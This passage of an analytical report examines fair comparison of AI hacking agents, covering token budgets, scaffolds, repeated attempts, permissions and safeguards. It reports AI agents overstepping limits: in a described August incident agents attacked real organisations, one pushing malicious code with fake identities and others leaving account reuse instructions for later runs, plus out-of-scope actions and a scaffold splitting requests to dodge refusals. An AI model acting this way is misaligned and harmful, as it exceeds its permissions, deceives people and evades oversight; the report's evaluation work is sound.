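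Lyptus Research found a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

A token budget 20 times larger made the horizon about seven times longer. AISI's power law implies that the horizon would have become at least 20 times longer if tokens had been the only obstacle, so long tasks must also be harder in ways that extra tokens don't fix.

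The budget also changes how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from large budgets. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

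The exact hours are less certain than the direction. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task in this suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

The 2-hour figure from July is also hard to reconcile with the May results, in which GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. The results may differ because AISI derived the July figure by cutting off longer runs after the fact, while the May agents worked under a cap enforced during the run.

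AISI had kept the 2.5 million token cap knowing that it understated what the models could do. Without it, the best models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. A low cap can therefore be useful for tracking a trend, but the absolute results are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve.

### Two scaffolds that swap rank

Suppose a team tests one model in two scaffolds. One is a plain loop that starts work at once but has no compaction. If its transcript grows by 2,000 tokens per turn, it fills a 200,000-token context window after 100 turns, and the attempt ends. By then it has processed about 10 million tokens, because it resends the transcript every turn. The other scaffold uses many tokens on a plan before doing anything else, but it has compaction, so it can continue.

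In this hypothetical example, each doubling of the token budget adds 7 points to the planning scaffold's success rate and 6 points to the plain loop's until the plain loop reaches its limit.

| Token budget | Plain loop | Planning scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 28% | 18% |
| 4 million | 34% | 25% |
| 8 million | 40% | 32% |
| 16 million | 42% | 39% |
| 32 million | 42% | 46% |
| 50 million | 42% | 51% |

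A team that tests only at 2 million tokens will report that planning lowers the score by 10 points, while a team that tests only at 50 million will report that it raises the score by 9. Each comparison gives both scaffolds the same budget, and each result is correct at that budget. The curves cross at about 21 million tokens. If a team instead compares the planning scaffold at 50 million with an old result for the plain loop at 2 million, it will report a gain of 23 points.

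The team could also test the plain loop with compaction added. If it kept gaining 6 points per doubling, it would reach 56% at 50 million tokens and beat the planning scaffold. That would mean the scaffold's advantage at large budgets came from compaction, and that planning was a handicap throughout.

Real agents show similar patterns. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The two models would have scored about the same on a test with a small token budget.

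*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds using the same model on a shape-packing puzzle. At about 100,000 tokens, a scaffold that evolves a population of solutions led an ordinary coding agent by more than 300 Elo points, which means it had the better solution in about 85% of comparisons. The coding agent caught up after about 1 million tokens but did not overtake it. These results come from five runs per scaffold on a single task.

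The crossover point also depends on how one counts tokens. Liu, Mang and colleagues excluded cached input on this puzzle. One of the coding agent's sessions used 100 million tokens in total, of which 3 million were uncached, so the agent would have appeared to catch up much later if they had counted every token.

### When a larger budget stops being useful

On some tests, more tokens barely improve scores. Every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on a defensive security test while spending less than some other models, although scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

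Equal caps can also be fair. In its comparison of coding scaffolds, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 8 million tokens in both Claude Code and the ReAct loop. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran it with 32 million. The estimated horizon barely changed, so the original cap is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for Claude Code.

A very large budget may also exceed what the attacker of concern would spend. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of three budgets. At $1 per attempt, the agent succeeds once ($100 per success). At $4 it succeeds 10 times ($40 per success), and at $10 it succeeds 12 times (about $83 per success). AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success also fell and then rose on their difficult tasks. Past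 the lowest point, most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

The cheapest budget isn't always the right one for judging risk, because an attacker with one valuable target may accept a higher cost for a better chance of success. A capability that appears only at $50,000 per success matters more for a government's hackers than for a lone criminal. But almost anyone could afford AISI's 50 million tokens, which cost about $10 per attempt, so the objection is weak for those tasks. It will also weaken for more expensive tasks as prices fall.

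In one respect, evaluators have tighter limits than attackers, because they must repeat many tasks to get a reliable estimate. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and it introduces a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. The tool saved 57% to 97% of planned runs in trials on public benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and writing. Savings on long hacking tasks may be smaller, because evaluators can run few repeats to begin with and a rare success may be the most important result.

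Readers can judge whether a token budget was realistic only if they know what it was. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for their five main benchmarks. The sources included research papers, company reports and leaderboards, and 42 of them did not state a token limit.

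## Repeated attempts and teams of agents

A scaffold can use a larger budget for more attempts instead of one longer attempt. Many multi-agent scaffolds do this by running several agents on the same target and keeping the best result. If such a team outperforms a single agent that had only one attempt, the extra attempts may explain the difference better than any collaboration between the agents.

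### The best of *k* attempts

An agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The pass@k formula follows from this:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success (*p*), the chance of at least one success is 14% with three attempts and 79% with 30. The number of attempts in published tests varies by about this much. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the number behind several scores: 3 for Cybench, 12 for OpenAI's test of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

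The formula assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose *p* is 10% and a check accepts every success but also 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 successes and 90 failures. An attacker who acts on the first accepted result will be right only 53% of the time, however many attempts the agent makes.

### Why the average success rate misleads

The *p* in the formula belongs to one task, but benchmarks usually report an average over many. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average is 50%, and putting that into the formula gives 87.5% for three attempts. But the success rate rises to 99.9% on the easy tasks and 27.1% on the hard ones, so the actual average is 63.5%. Most of the extra attempts go to tasks that the agent would have solved anyway or still can't solve. Using the average always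 overstates the result unless every task is equally hard.

The error grows with the number of attempts. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all *k* attempts fail is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

After ten attempts, about 9% of the tasks remain unsolved, whereas applying the formula to the average success rate of 50% would predict 0.1%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to get past models' safeguards. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts. The average failure rate usually fell much more slowly, because a few problems or prompts with tiny success rates accounted for most of the remaining failures.

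The remedy is to calculate the best-of-*k* success rate for each task and then average across tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from them include a success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* attempts from *a*. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, the best of three succeeds 62% of the time.

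### Three independent workers against one agent

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on 20 small targets (10 web services and 10 compiled programs), each with one known flaw. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) ran in every design on every target, once with the source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs, or 120 per design. A run counted as a validated detection if the system named the right type of flaw and a working exploit confirmed it.

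| Design | Validated detection | Cost per validated finding | Spending per run (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | $0.058 | $0.03 |
| Three independent workers | 64.2% | $0.143 | $0.09 |
| Peer voting | 45.8% | $0.212 | $0.10 |
| Central planner | 36.7% | $0.115 | $0.04 |
| Hybrid | 51.7% | $0.155 | $0.08 |

The last column is the cost per validated finding multiplied by the share of runs that produced one. For the single agent, this is $0.058 × 0.508, or just under $0.03. Multiplying each design's figure by its 120 runs and adding the results gives $40.88, which matches the total that David and Gervais report.

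They describe the budgets as matched, but the only limit they state for a whole run is 1,800 seconds. The average run took 152 seconds, so fewer than one in ten can have reached it. With a limit this loose, each design spent whatever its structure required, and the three workers spent 3.1 times as much as the single agent. (GPT-5.2 accounts for about 63% of all the money, so the ratio mostly reflects that model.)

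The three-worker design is nearly the same as running the single agent three times. Each worker makes its own list of suspected flaws and tests them, as the single agent does. The workers never communicate, and at the end the scaffold picks the strongest result, preferring results with a confirmed exploit. David and Gervais call this "best-of-N selection".

The obvious comparison is the single agent's own best of three, but neither the main paper nor the appendices report it. It can't be calculated from the 600 runs either, because each combination of design, model, target and access ran only once. Putting 50.8% into the formula gives 88%, which repeats the averaging error because success rates varied widely between cases. If each target is counted separately with and without source code, there are 40 cases of 15 runs each. Every run succeeded in 11 of these cases, and none did in another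 11.

A better estimate uses the success rate in each of the 40 cases, which David and Gervais give in an appendix. Applying the formula to each case and averaging the results gives 63% for three attempts, almost the same as the three workers' 64.2%. The estimate is rough because the rates pool all five designs and all three models. It will be too high wherever one model reliably finds a flaw that another never finds. Still, it suggests that extra attempts can account for most or all of the three workers' lead.

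Retries also explain why the three workers' lead over the single agent was larger without source code (20.0 points) than with it (6.7 points). Retries help only on targets that an agent solves in some attempts but not all. Of the 20 targets, 11 were in this group without source code and 7 with it.

### What the other teams got for their money

In the peer-voting design, three agents each name their top suspicion, and the scaffold tests the most popular one and, if that fails, the runner-up. It cost slightly more than the three independent workers, and its rate of finding flaws was 18 points lower. The central planner tests only its first suspicion, and it scored 14 points below the single agent, which works through its whole list. The hybrid tests one suspicion from each of two branches. It cost 2.7 times as much as the single agent and had one more success in 120 runs.

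*PACE* proposes a rule for interpreting such results when spending is unequal. A team that fails to beat a baseline that used no more resources has shown no benefit from coordination. To show a benefit, it must beat a baseline that used at least as much. The single agent spent less than every team here, so the low scores of peer voting and the central planner are evidence against those designs, but the three workers' win does not show that they used their money better.

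David and Gervais acknowledge that these forms of coordination were limited. The voting agents exchanged only their top choices, and the validators could recheck a suspicion but not redirect the search. The poor results are therefore evidence against discarding suspicions before testing them, but only weak evidence about teams whose agents share what they learn during an attack.

### A single agent with three tries

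Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, ran the kind of comparison missing from David and Gervais's study. They tested GPT-5 in three designs on 30 web-hacking exercises, running each exercise three times per design. The first design was a single agent. The second added an evaluator that could reject a proposed action and ask for a better one, and the third also added a planner that explored the target first.

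| Design | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs out of 90 | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 |
| With planner and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 |

With three tries each, the designs tie at 19 exercises. The single agent's results also show the averaging error. Its 50% success rate per run would imply 87.5% for three tries, but it reached 63%.

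Coordination still helped here. The full team succeeded in eight more runs than the single agent, about two and a half times the typical variation between reruns of these exercises. This counts as a benefit under the rule from *PACE* because the single agent spent more. About $1.80 per exercise buys two runs of the single agent or three of the full team. Two runs of the single agent would solve about 17 exercises on average, based on the counts in the table, while three runs of the team solved 19.

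Successful runs took about 11 steps in every design, so the difference in cost came mainly from failures. The single agent often ran irrelevant checks until it hit the 50-step limit, while the full team tended to recognise that its plan had failed and stop earlier. But the team was slower, averaging 926 seconds per run against the single agent's 337.

More attempts would probably not have solved many of the remaining 11 exercises. In seven of them, the planner never identified the flaw. The three cross-site scripting exercises required a browser, which none of the agents had.

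Bouchari and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 19 of the 30 exercises, and they describe its performance as comparable to that of their own designs. But Claude Code had only one try at each exercise, and the GPT-5 designs solved 15 to 18 exercises per run. Claude Code therefore did better than "comparable" suggests, though it cost $1.26 per run and used a different model.

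### Equal limits on thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require several facts, giving both the same limit on thinking tokens. These tokens are the text a model writes while reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. A single agent could use the whole limit in one call, while a team of five had to divide it. The tests covered four models and five team designs, with limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens.

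With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design, debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. The teams did better at 100 tokens, which was too few for either side to reason usefully.

Here too, agents and teams used different numbers of tokens under the same limit. With Qwen3-30B on one of the two question sets and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3%. A team that picked the best of several independent answers averaged 5,571 and got the same score. The extra tokens favoured the teams, so the difference strengthens the finding that they had no general advantage.

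The exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set with a limit of 5,000 tokens, where debate scored 47.0% and the plain single agent scored 41.9%. A single agent told to consider several interpretations first reached 45.5%, so better prompting closed most of the gap. Gemini also doesn't strictly enforce the thinking limit, which makes its results less exact.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that team members write from that context. Because *M* is derived from *C*, it can't contain more information about the answer:

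*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*. But real models can lose track of relevant facts in a long context, so a team may help by breaking the work into cleaner pieces. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced part of the models' written reasoning with random tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30%, but a team working in sequence was clearly better at 70%.

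This matters for hacking because long attacks produce long, cluttered transcripts. Tran and Kiela's tasks involved no tools and no target to attack, so the study is only indirect evidence about hacking agents. It does give a reason to expect teams to help more on a large network than on a short exercise.

### Where coordination can still help

*PACE* audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single pass by one model. When the single pass was replaced with several independent samples, usually combined by a vote, 53 of those wins disappeared. Only 15 of the 53 had been clearly larger than noise in the original comparison. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion does not estimate how often published wins would disappear in general.

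In one of the nine, Wunderlich and colleagues found that teams scored an average of 2.0 points higher at roughly comparable compute. This comparison covers only two configurations, and the auditors had to read it from published charts of accuracy against cost.

*PACE* identifies three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different information, an outside check can confirm or reject their answers, or they use different models that make different mistakes. Hacking can meet all three. One agent may find a password that another needs, and a successful login confirms that the password is right. Question-answering results may therefore understate what teams can do in an attack.

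Splitting information among agents can also create the problem that the team then has to solve. In one *PACE* experiment, five agents each saw part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote with nearly the same token use scored 1.0%. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and a single agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5%.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects in both directions. On financial analysis, where agents can study filings and news separately, a centrally coordinated team scored 63.1% and a single agent scored 34.9%. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every team did worse than the single agent. The agents in both studies could use tools, so their work was closer to hacking than Tran and Kiela's questions were.

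Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but the teams of agents used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The teams' losses on planning tasks are convincing because they used more tokens and still did worse. Their gain on financial tasks could reflect coordination, extra computation or both.

Kim and colleagues' independent agents also show why the check matters. On the planning task, they scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. The scaffold joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so a correct answer from one agent had no priority over the others' mistakes. David and Gervais's scaffold instead chose a result with a confirmed exploit, and its independent workers beat the single agent.

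### When an attacker can try again

Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can restart as often as they like, and nobody sees the failures. The same is true of searching open-source software for flaws, as in Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD. But a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, and a company may block an address that sends suspicious requests.

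Detection puts a ceiling on what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose defenders notice each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the attacker out for good. An attempt ends the campaign through success with probability *p* or through detection with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is therefore

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

With *p* at 10% and no detection, an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets in. If defenders catch 5% of failures, the chance of getting in falls to 69%, and if they catch half, it falls to 18%. These figures hold only if *p* stays the same. The chance would be higher if the attacker learned from failures and lower if failures put the defenders on alert.

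The ceiling applies to one target. A criminal group willing to break into any of a thousand companies can treat each company as a fresh attempt, so failing at one matters little, whereas a spy who needs a particular ministry's files can't switch targets.

An attacker can also build a copy of the target, improve the agent on the copy, and then attack the real system once, as Wei and colleagues describe. They tested five ways of improving an agent, including repeated attempts, further training and changes to the scaffold. With 8 hours on a high-end graphics processor, an attacker could raise the score on a set of beginner exercises by more than 40% relative to the baseline. Repeated attempts on the real target require that it can be reset, but the attacker can train the agent and change the scaffold beforehand.

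The right score for a risk assessment therefore depends on the attack. If the attacker can retry freely, the relevant measure is the best of *k* runs at a total cost the attacker can afford. With three tries, Bouchari and colleagues' single agent and full team reach the same 19 exercises. If the attacker has only one chance, the success rate per run matters more, and it was 50% for the single agent and 59% for the team.

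## Permissions, starting access and safeguards

Permissions, written *p* in the notation above, are what a test lets an agent reach or do. Evaluators decide whether the agent can read the target's source code, use the internet or log in as an employee, and where in the network it starts. They also decide whether anyone defends the target and whether the model's safeguards are on. Two agents with the same model, budget and number of attempts can score very differently if these conditions differ.

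### Which way each condition biases a comparison

The last column of the table gives the bias when a condition applies only to the new agent. If the condition applies only to the baseline, the bias is in the opposite direction.

| Condition | Why it changes the score | Effect on the new agent's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The agent can read how the target works instead of probing it from outside | Inflates it |
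| Internet access | The agent can find tools, documentation and sometimes the answer | Usually inflates it |
| Login details | The agent can skip the work of obtaining them | Inflates it |
| Start inside the network | The agent can skip the outer defences | Inflates it |
| Administrator rights | On its own machine, the agent can install tools; on the target, it may already have most of what it needs | Inflates it |
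| Active defenders | Someone may slow the agent down or lock it out | Shrinks it |
| Safeguards on | The model may refuse, or a filter may block it | Shrinks it |

These effects can be larger than the scaffold's effect. In David and Gervais's study of single agents and teams, agents confirmed flaws in 67.0% of runs with source code and 32.7% of runs without it. That 34-point gap is larger than the 27-point gap between the study's best and worst designs.

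"Active defenders" can also mean very different things. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes simulated networks with AI defenders. One defender, based on Claude Opus 4.6, changed passwords before the attacker could use them and tripled the time the attacker needed. Another detected the attacker about ten times sooner but lost that advantage because it didn't change the passwords and locked itself out. A defender that only slows an attack can still make it fail if the test has a time limit. For example, an attack that takes 4 hours without a defender and 12 with one fails under a 10-hour limit.

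Attacking and defending agents may also need different standards of success. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which defending agents patched flaws 54.3% of the time and attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead disappeared when their patches also had to satisfy operational constraints.

Testing two models with identical safeguard settings can be unfair if one refuses more often. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose a newer model would complete 80% of a set of tasks if it never refused, and an older one would complete 50%. If they refused at those two rates, regardless of the task, they would score 6.8% and 20.5%, and the more capable model would look much weaker. Ordinary test prompts may trigger fewer refusals, but the results would still understate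 the newer model's capability more than the older one's.

Evaluators who want to measure capability therefore switch off safeguards for every model. They need to specify which safeguards, because removing an external filter doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model itself.

### The Zero Energy result

AISI's Zero Energy test, published in December 2026, combined several of these conditions. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each agent started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

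GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if Sol had been run only three times and failed each time, a complete split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would occur by chance only about once in 455 times.

The agents started in a better position than AISI intended. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router let them disguise where their connections came from and reach protected internal services, so they did not have to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards this as "assumed compromise", meaning a test that starts after the intruder has got partway in. The next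 version of the range will separately test agents that start outside the network and agents that start with a foothold inside it.

The fault was in the range's router, not in one model's settings, so Sol presumably had the same opening. If Sol didn't notice it, Sol faced a harder route than the other two, but that would reflect a difference in ability rather than permissions.

Most of the result still holds as a comparison between models. All three attacked the same range, with no safeguards or defenders. Sol's score was already zero, so correcting the router could only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged. The Astra models would keep their lead unless the outer machines stopped them completely.

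The size of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Sol is less certain. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Zero Energy also had no defenders, and the lead might be smaller than it was there against a security team actively looking for intruders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra beat Sol by 100% to 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, but the two models were nearly level on evasion, at 52% and 51%.

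Both Astra models had perfect success rates, so run time and cost are more informative for comparing them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

**As an absolute claim**, the result needs more qualification. The chance of a complete attack from outside is

P(complete attack) = P(getting in) × P(taking over, once in)

Because of the router fault, Zero Energy measured only something close to the second factor, the chance of success once the agent has access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts that factor above about 78% with 95% confidence. If the agent could get in only 20% of the time, the complete attack would succeed 16% to 20% of the time.

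Other conditions made the task easier. The range had automatic protection software but no security team, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, though Thesis9 points out that a small network offers an attacker fewer ways in.

The agents had no internet access or human help, which made the task harder. AISI thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results, and calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do in general, but their success rate against a defended company could be below the 100% measured here.

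In September, Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to fully hardened targets. Three months later, the same model compromised a network that AISI describes as hardened. Both findings can be correct, because the targets and starting positions differed and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Its definition matters because AISI treats its result as support for OpenAI's Critical rating, which refers to hardened targets.

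AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. The result is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary user could do with the model. It is more relevant to someone who gets around the safeguards, or to the approved security users who have access to a version with fewer refusals.

Some press coverage introduced its own confounded baseline by saying that the model had done in five hours what took humans five months. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, while AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. Thesis9 objects that this compares passing a test with building one. No human team attacked the network for comparison.

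### Internet access after the August incident

Until the summer of 2026, AISI routinely gave agents internet access in its hacking tests so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models had this access on two cyber ranges and the developers' misuse filters were off. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

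Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. The test was partly to blame, because a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. However, agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

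The incident also showed that, with an open internet connection, one run can change the conditions for later runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, although formulas such as pass@k assume they are.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. Evaluators may still allow internet access, but they now have to justify it in each case. Zero Energy ran with the internet off throughout.

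This makes it harder to compare results over time. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones date from April, when internet access was standard, so the agents probably had it. Suppose an older model scored 40% on a range with internet access and a newer one scores 45% on the same range without it. If internet access would add 10 points to the newer model's score, the real gain is 15 points, not the published 5. Rerunning the older model offline would give a cleaner comparison. AISI's comparison between the Astra models and Sol doesn't have this problem, because AISI ran all three under the new rule.

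An offline score is also a less direct guide to what attackers can do, since they have the internet. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which web search raised an agent's score on hacking exercises from 12.59% to 24.07%. But several of the submitted flags came from published solutions. A real attacker can look up known flaws in a company's software but won't find a published solution for breaking into that company's network. The offline score therefore probably understates what such an attacker can do, and the online score probably overstates it.

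Zero Energy was new, so it had no published solutions. Working offline mainly deprived the agents of tools and documentation, and AISI reports that they built or repaired tools themselves. For future ranges, AISI is developing finer network controls to restrict what agents can reach while keeping the tests realistic. An evaluator could, for example, allow downloads from a fixed list of sources and block everything else.

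### How agents actually get the flag

On capture-the-flag tasks, evaluators usually treat a correct flag as proof that the agent carried out the intended attack. Milner and colleagues tested this assumption by reconstructing 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 exercises from four benchmarks. For each flag, they checked whether the logs showed an attack on the target before the flag first appeared. Two AI judges labelled the steps, and people reviewed the cases where the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning.

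The agents recovered 1,056 flags, by the following routes. Some of the counts are calculated from published percentages.

| Route to the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the target, visible in the log | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the target, with no attack visible | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
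| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

If only the first row counts as success, the overall success rate falls from 76% of usable attempts to 55%. That standard seems too strict, because working out a flag by reasoning is a legitimate way to solve some exercises, such as code-breaking puzzles. Counting the second row as well gives 64%.

Under the strict standard, each model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 points. A model that led another by more than about 5 points would therefore stay ahead, but smaller leads might not hold. The original and corrected rankings correlated at only 0.60, and on one of the four benchmarks they were essentially unrelated. The correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model.

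Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 labels and agreed with 93.5% of those marking an attack and 86.7% of those marking no visible attack. Some of the 151 exposed flags may therefore have come from real attacks, though probably too few to change the overall conclusion.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target because of a network fault, so it searched the exercise organisers' public code repository and found a write-up that contained the flag. The official result was a success, even though the agent had never been able to attempt the task. Without internet access, the agent would have failed, and that result would have been equally uninformative about the model's ability.

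Cutting off the internet would have removed few of the shortcuts in this study. Agents looked up only about 8 of the 1,056 flags online, while the targets exposed 151. Evaluators would gain more by checking that an agent can't read the flag without solving the task.

Milner and colleagues ran every model in the same scaffold, so their results can't show whether some scaffolds find more shortcuts than others. One reason to suspect they do is that only scaffolds with web search can look up a published solution. If a team adds web search along with a new planner, some of the planner's apparent benefit may come from looked-up answers.

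Agents also take shortcuts that break the rules of the test. AISI found that every model it tested attempted out-of-scope actions in its hacking evaluations. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. If all of those runs had counted as successes, removing them would cut Mythos Preview's score by about 8 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 14. The true reductions would be smaller because some attempts must have failed.

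An agent that succeeds by an unintended route can still have shown a real capability. Zero Energy's router fault was also unintended, but real companies misconfigure their routers too, so an agent that exploits such a mistake has shown a skill useful to an attacker. Finding a flag in an organiser's repository shows much less, because a real target has no equivalent.

### A scaffold that needs wide permissions

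Some scaffolds work only if the agent has source code, administrator rights or a foothold in the network. Under the earlier rule, a difference is part of the treatment if a user gets it by installing the scaffold and its benefit carries over to other tasks. Asking who can grant the permission helps in applying that rule here.

An attacker controls their own machine and can give the agent administrator rights and internet access there. Both agents in a comparison should have the same rights. If the new scaffold can use them and the old one can't, the resulting difference is a real scaffold effect.

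Nobody gets a company's source code or an employee's password by installing a scaffold. If only the new agent has them, they are confounders, even if the scaffold can't run without them. The fair comparison gives them to both agents, then withholds them from both. Suppose the results are:

| | Without source code | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 20% | 35% |
| New scaffold | 0% | 50% |

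A paper that compares each agent in its usual conditions would report a gain of 30 points, from 20% to 50%. The gain is only 15 points when both agents have the source code. Without the code, the new scaffold scores 0%, and that score belongs in the results table. Leaving it blank because the scaffold doesn't support the condition would hide a limitation that matters to anyone who lacks the code.

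For open-source targets, the 15-point gain applies because everyone has the code. For other targets, a sensible attacker would use the plain agent and gain nothing. If 40% of an attacker's targets are open-source and the scores are typical, access to the new scaffold raises the overall success rate by 0.4 × 15, or 6 points.

The same approach works for a scaffold that needs a foothold, but the attacker may get one by other means, such as buying a stolen password. The price of the password then counts toward the cost of the attack. Starting both agents from a foothold makes the comparison fair for this attacker, but not for one who has to break in using only the agent.

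Safeguards are harder to classify. A scaffold may help mainly by dividing the work into requests that look harmless, so that the model refuses less often. Such a scaffold could make a large difference to what a member of the public can do with the model when safeguards are on, but may show no effect when they are off for both agents. The lower refusal rate is part of the treatment, since anyone who installs the scaffold gets it, and an evaluator who tests only with safeguards off would miss it.

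## Methods for making comparisons fair

A normalization rule makes two conditions comparable by holding something equal, such as tokens, money or the scaffold, but no rule holds everything equal. Two scaffolds that process the same number of tokens usually cost different amounts, and two models in the same scaffold may not be equally suited to it. The right rule therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

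*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring both sides the same way. It recommends holding prompts and settings constant only when evaluators want to know how those prompts and settings perform. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do need to find the conditions in which it works best.

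| Rule | What it holds equal | Question it answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps | The most that each side may use | Which side does better within this limit? | The cap may cut one side short and never affect the other |
| Equal tokens | The tokens each side actually processes | Which side makes better use of its tokens? | Tokens differ in price, and matching runs afterwards can remove a real scaffold effect |
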